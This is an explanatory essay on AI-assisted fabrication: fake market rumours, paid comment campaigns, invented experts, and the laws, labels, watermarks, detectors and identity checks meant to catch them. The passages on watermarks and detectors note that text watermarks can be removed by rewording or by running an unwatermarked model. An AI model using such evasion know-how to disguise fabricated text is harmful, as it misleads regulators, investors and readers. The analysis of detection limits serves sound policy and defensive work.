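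每日经济新闻 is more optimistic, arguing that investigations are getting easier because drafting with AI, posting and trading all leave digital records. It credits big data with finding Sun despite his small profit. But investors had also reported him to a hotline, and the company had sent him a lawyer's letter, so he was not hard to find. A fabricator who posts through a disposable account and trades in someone else's name would be a better test of whether investigations are getting easier.

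Fines also work badly on people who cannot pay them, such as a trader already deep in debt. If he could pay at most 100,000 yuan of the 400,000 yuan fine, deterring him would require a 46 percent chance of catching him, up from 17.5 percent.

A quick denial can help people trading on a false story in a way that punishment years later cannot. The soda ash producer announced on 1 December 2023, the day after the articles appeared, that the earthquake had not affected production, according to 安. Futures trading had already resumed the previous evening. Tian Lihui, an economist at Nankai University, has suggested a fast channel for company denials and the right to ask for a temporary trading halt during a serious rumour. Halts would need care, because someone could start a false rumour to trigger one and stop others from selling.

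### Experts and comments

Lying about shares is a crime partly because investors lose money. But when a business uses an invented gardening expert to get a link from a newspaper, it takes no money from the newspaper or its readers, and the rival it overtakes in search results may never know why.

The US federal mail and wire fraud statutes protect only money and property. In *Cleveland* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that a state's unissued gambling licence was not property, so lying to get one was not mail fraud. In *Ciminelli* (2023), it ruled that depriving someone of information they need for a business decision is not enough for wire fraud either. Lying to win some of the prizes Krueger wrote about, such as import licences, could therefore fall outside these statutes.

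Since 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones from customers who do not exist. The rule probably doesn't cover fabricated experts who give advice without endorsing a product, such as an invented gardener who explains how to prune roses.

It is also a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a US federal agency if the statement could influence its decision. An invented $14,000 quote for rewiring a building seems to meet that test. A false name under a form letter is a harder case, because agencies do not have to consider how many comments they receive. The law applies only to federal matters, so it would not normally cover letters to a regional air quality board or a state panel on solar power.

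Lobbying disclosure does little to fill the gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register and name their clients if they contact federal officials often enough. But a comment filed in response to an official notice does not count as a lobbying contact, and a company does not have to register because it pays a firm to get members of the public to write. In 2007 Congress considered requiring disclosure of such paid campaigns but dropped the idea. A company can still pay for thousands of letters without revealing its role, and the client behind the CiviClick emails in California remains unknown.

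Congress could require campaigns to name whoever pays for them. Banning lies would be harder, because the Supreme Court held in *Alvarez* (2012) that the Constitution protects some deliberate lies, including a false claim to have won a military medal. Disclosure is also the better remedy for something like Philip Morris's letter-writing tool, whose users were mostly real people. An official who knows that one company's tool wrote 20,000 letters can treat them as form letters.

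### Labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose this to their audience. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a late amendment gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. That grace period has just ended.

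The second duty has a large exception for text. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), a publisher need not label text that a person has reviewed and that someone takes editorial responsibility for. The European Commission's guidelines say the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so running a spell-checker is not enough. (In European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), officials noted that the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted in every EU language. The duties in the Act apply regardless.)

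In the EU, Article 50 would have required someone running a business like Sun's to label his articles, because they covered economic news and he checked nothing. Woolcott's forged letters would have needed no public label, because he sent them privately to one company. Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But someone already risking prison for fraud is unlikely to disclose that AI wrote the evidence.

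The hidden marks are harder to avoid, at least for images. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for signed metadata, which records where a file came from, and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The code exempts text below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which excludes many public comments and most market rumours. A fabricator can also reword the text with another tool, or download a model and run it without a watermark.

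China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata, users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for the metadata and warn readers about suspected AI content. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of that user for at least six months. This approach makes both fabricators and dissidents easier to trace. The EU guidelines instead say that marking should reveal how content was made without processing information about who made it.

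Labels could help the fabricator. Suppose that of 1,000 articles, 400 are honest and written with AI, 100 are false and written with AI, and 500 are honest and written by people. If only the honest publishers label their AI articles, the false share of unlabelled articles rises from 10 to 17 percent. Readers should then trust unlabelled articles less, but they may well trust them more. Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false ones without warnings.

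### Detectors

AI detectors are better than their reputation, which dates from 2023. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26 percent of AI text that year and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven other detectors, which on average labelled more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written.

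*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, rarely flagged human text or missed AI text, with both error rates close to zero even on passages under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem human. It was the only one that could keep false alarms below 0.5 percent without missing much more AI text. These results are encouraging, but newer models have come out since, and most people who use a detector do not use the best one. Two detectors failed to flag the invented freelancer's article in *Wired* as AI-generated.

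A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still cause trouble when most of the texts are human. Say an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which AI wrote 500, and its detector catches 90 percent of those. The number of comments it flags depends on how often it flags human text by mistake:

| False-alarm rate | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
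| 0.5% | 450 | about 48 | 90% |
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

Even a correct flag doesn't establish whether a comment comes from a real person. Suppose 100 of the 500 AI comments come from invented people, and the other 400 from real people who wanted help with their English. Another 100 comments from invented people were written without AI. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector flags 545 comments, including 90 of the AI fakes and about one of the fakes written without AI. An official who discarded every flagged comment would lose 454 from real people to remove 91 fakes, and 109 fakes would remain.

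Confusing AI-written text with false text would also have spoiled a search for false market news. Wang Yongfeng's story was mostly a real article with a few words changed, so a perfect AI detector should have classified it as human-written. A company's true announcement may be flagged as AI-written because a press officer used a chatbot to tidy it up.

Detection works better when investigators look at behaviour rather than text. The British health department found the bots in its vaping consultation through their timing, their internet addresses and the way they moved through the form. The FCA linked Woolcott's characters to one phone. These methods do not depend on the quality of the writing, so a better model does not help a fabricator evade them. A text detector still helps investigators decide which messages to examine first.

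### Checking the source

Checks on a source answer different questions, and each has its own way of failing:

| Check | What it can confirm | What still gets through | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance record | Who issued a file, and that nobody has changed it | A lie from the real issuer, or from a hijacked account | Honest people whose files have no signature |
| Confirming a commenter's identity | That a real person sent the comment | Real people whom someone paid or misled | People with a reason to stay anonymous |
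| Calling a bidder's bank | That the account and the money exist | A rich bidder who does not intend to buy | Genuine bidders, in delay |
| Checking an expert's record | That the qualifications are real | A real expert with a hidden sponsor | Newcomers |

Provenance is a verifiable record of who made a document or image, and when. If HSBC signed its letters digitally, a company could check Woolcott's forgery against the bank's public key and see it fail. This check is useful only once nearly all of a bank's real letters are signed, because until then a missing signature proves little. A signature also doesn't show that a statement is true, and it would not have helped in 2013, when the false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account.

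A company can already make most of the same checks by phone. In its April 2026 bulletin, the FCA warned about manipulators who approach small British companies directly. It told directors to find out who the investors are, confirm that the offer is genuine and check the investors' record in similar deals before going any further. Conventus Law's *UK – FCA Bulletin 62* advises companies to verify the bidder's documents and finances independently. In practice, this means getting the bank's number from somewhere other than the bidder's letter. A bank will not discuss a customer's account with a stranger unless the customer asks it to, which Woolcott could not have done. He had also invented a solicitor at a real law firm, and calling the firm or checking the profession's public register would have exposed that in minutes.

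Meeting a bidder does not always expose a fake bid. Touchstone's chief executive met Woolcott in person, and in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be his colleagues. It is safer to contact the organisation the bidder claims to represent through a channel the bidder did not supply.

The bank check would miss the other scheme in the FCA's bulletin, in which the investor has real money. According to Conventus Law, he offers to fund a small company in exchange for shares and a large number of warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. False or misleading advertising then drives up the share price. If he holds five million warrants at 10p and the price rises from 8p to 16p, he can exercise them and sell the shares for a profit of £300,000. The warning signs are his earlier deals,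 the number of warrants and any burst of online promotion.

Companies have a reason to make these checks, because a false bid can damage their reputation and make it harder to raise money. But most of the benefit goes to investors who would otherwise have bought at the inflated price. In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, Şimşek argues that this kind of work is systematically underprovided while fabrication gets cheaper. Regulators therefore have a reason to require a few basic checks instead of just recommending them.

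### What honest people pay

Agencies could make commenters confirm an email address or phone number. This would not stop a determined company, but it would make fake comments more expensive. The broadband companies' 8.5 million comments cost 49 cents each. If each had needed a working phone number at an extra $1, the bill would have risen from $4.2 million to about $12.7 million.

Identity checks also burden honest commenters. Someone who values her time at $20 an hour and stands to lose $5 from a rule will give up if commenting takes more than 15 minutes. A slow check would therefore leave the agency hearing from professionals and people with a lot at stake, much as it did before commenting became easy.

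A gentler option is to contact a random sample of the supposed senders. If a fifth of a campaign's comments are fake and the agency manages to speak to 20 of these people, it has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one who did not send theirs. With five, the chance is 67 percent. Reaching people is difficult, though. The California air board emailed 172 and heard back from only five. Agencies could ask for a phone number when someone comments, call a few people and delete the rest of the numbers. Marcum and Paine mention that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked in October 2026 for views on how agencies should process comments.

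Some people have good reasons not to give a name. A farm worker who reports that a pesticide makes her ill may lose her job if her employer reads the comment. The US Supreme Court recognised the interest in anonymity in *McIntyre* (1995), when it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. An agency can protect her by checking her identity privately and publishing the comment without it, though she then has to trust the agency to keep her details safe. The agency could also accept fully anonymous comments and use them only as leads. If she writes that workers in a particular orchard are falling ill, an inspector can check without knowing who she is.

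Checks on experts are hardest on people at the start of their careers. Suppose 100 experts offer comments to a newspaper. Thirty are invented, and 15 of the 70 real ones are new and have no trace online. A journalist who rejects everyone she cannot find in a search might turn away 25 of the invented experts and all 15 newcomers, while five invented experts with carefully built websites get through. For doctors and solicitors, she can instead use a professional register, which lists people from the day they qualify. A fabricator cannot easily add himself to it. She should then call the person using contact details from the register or an employer, in case someone is using a real professional's name. Gardeners and interior designers have no such register, so she may have to ask a newcomer for the name of a client or teacher and call them.
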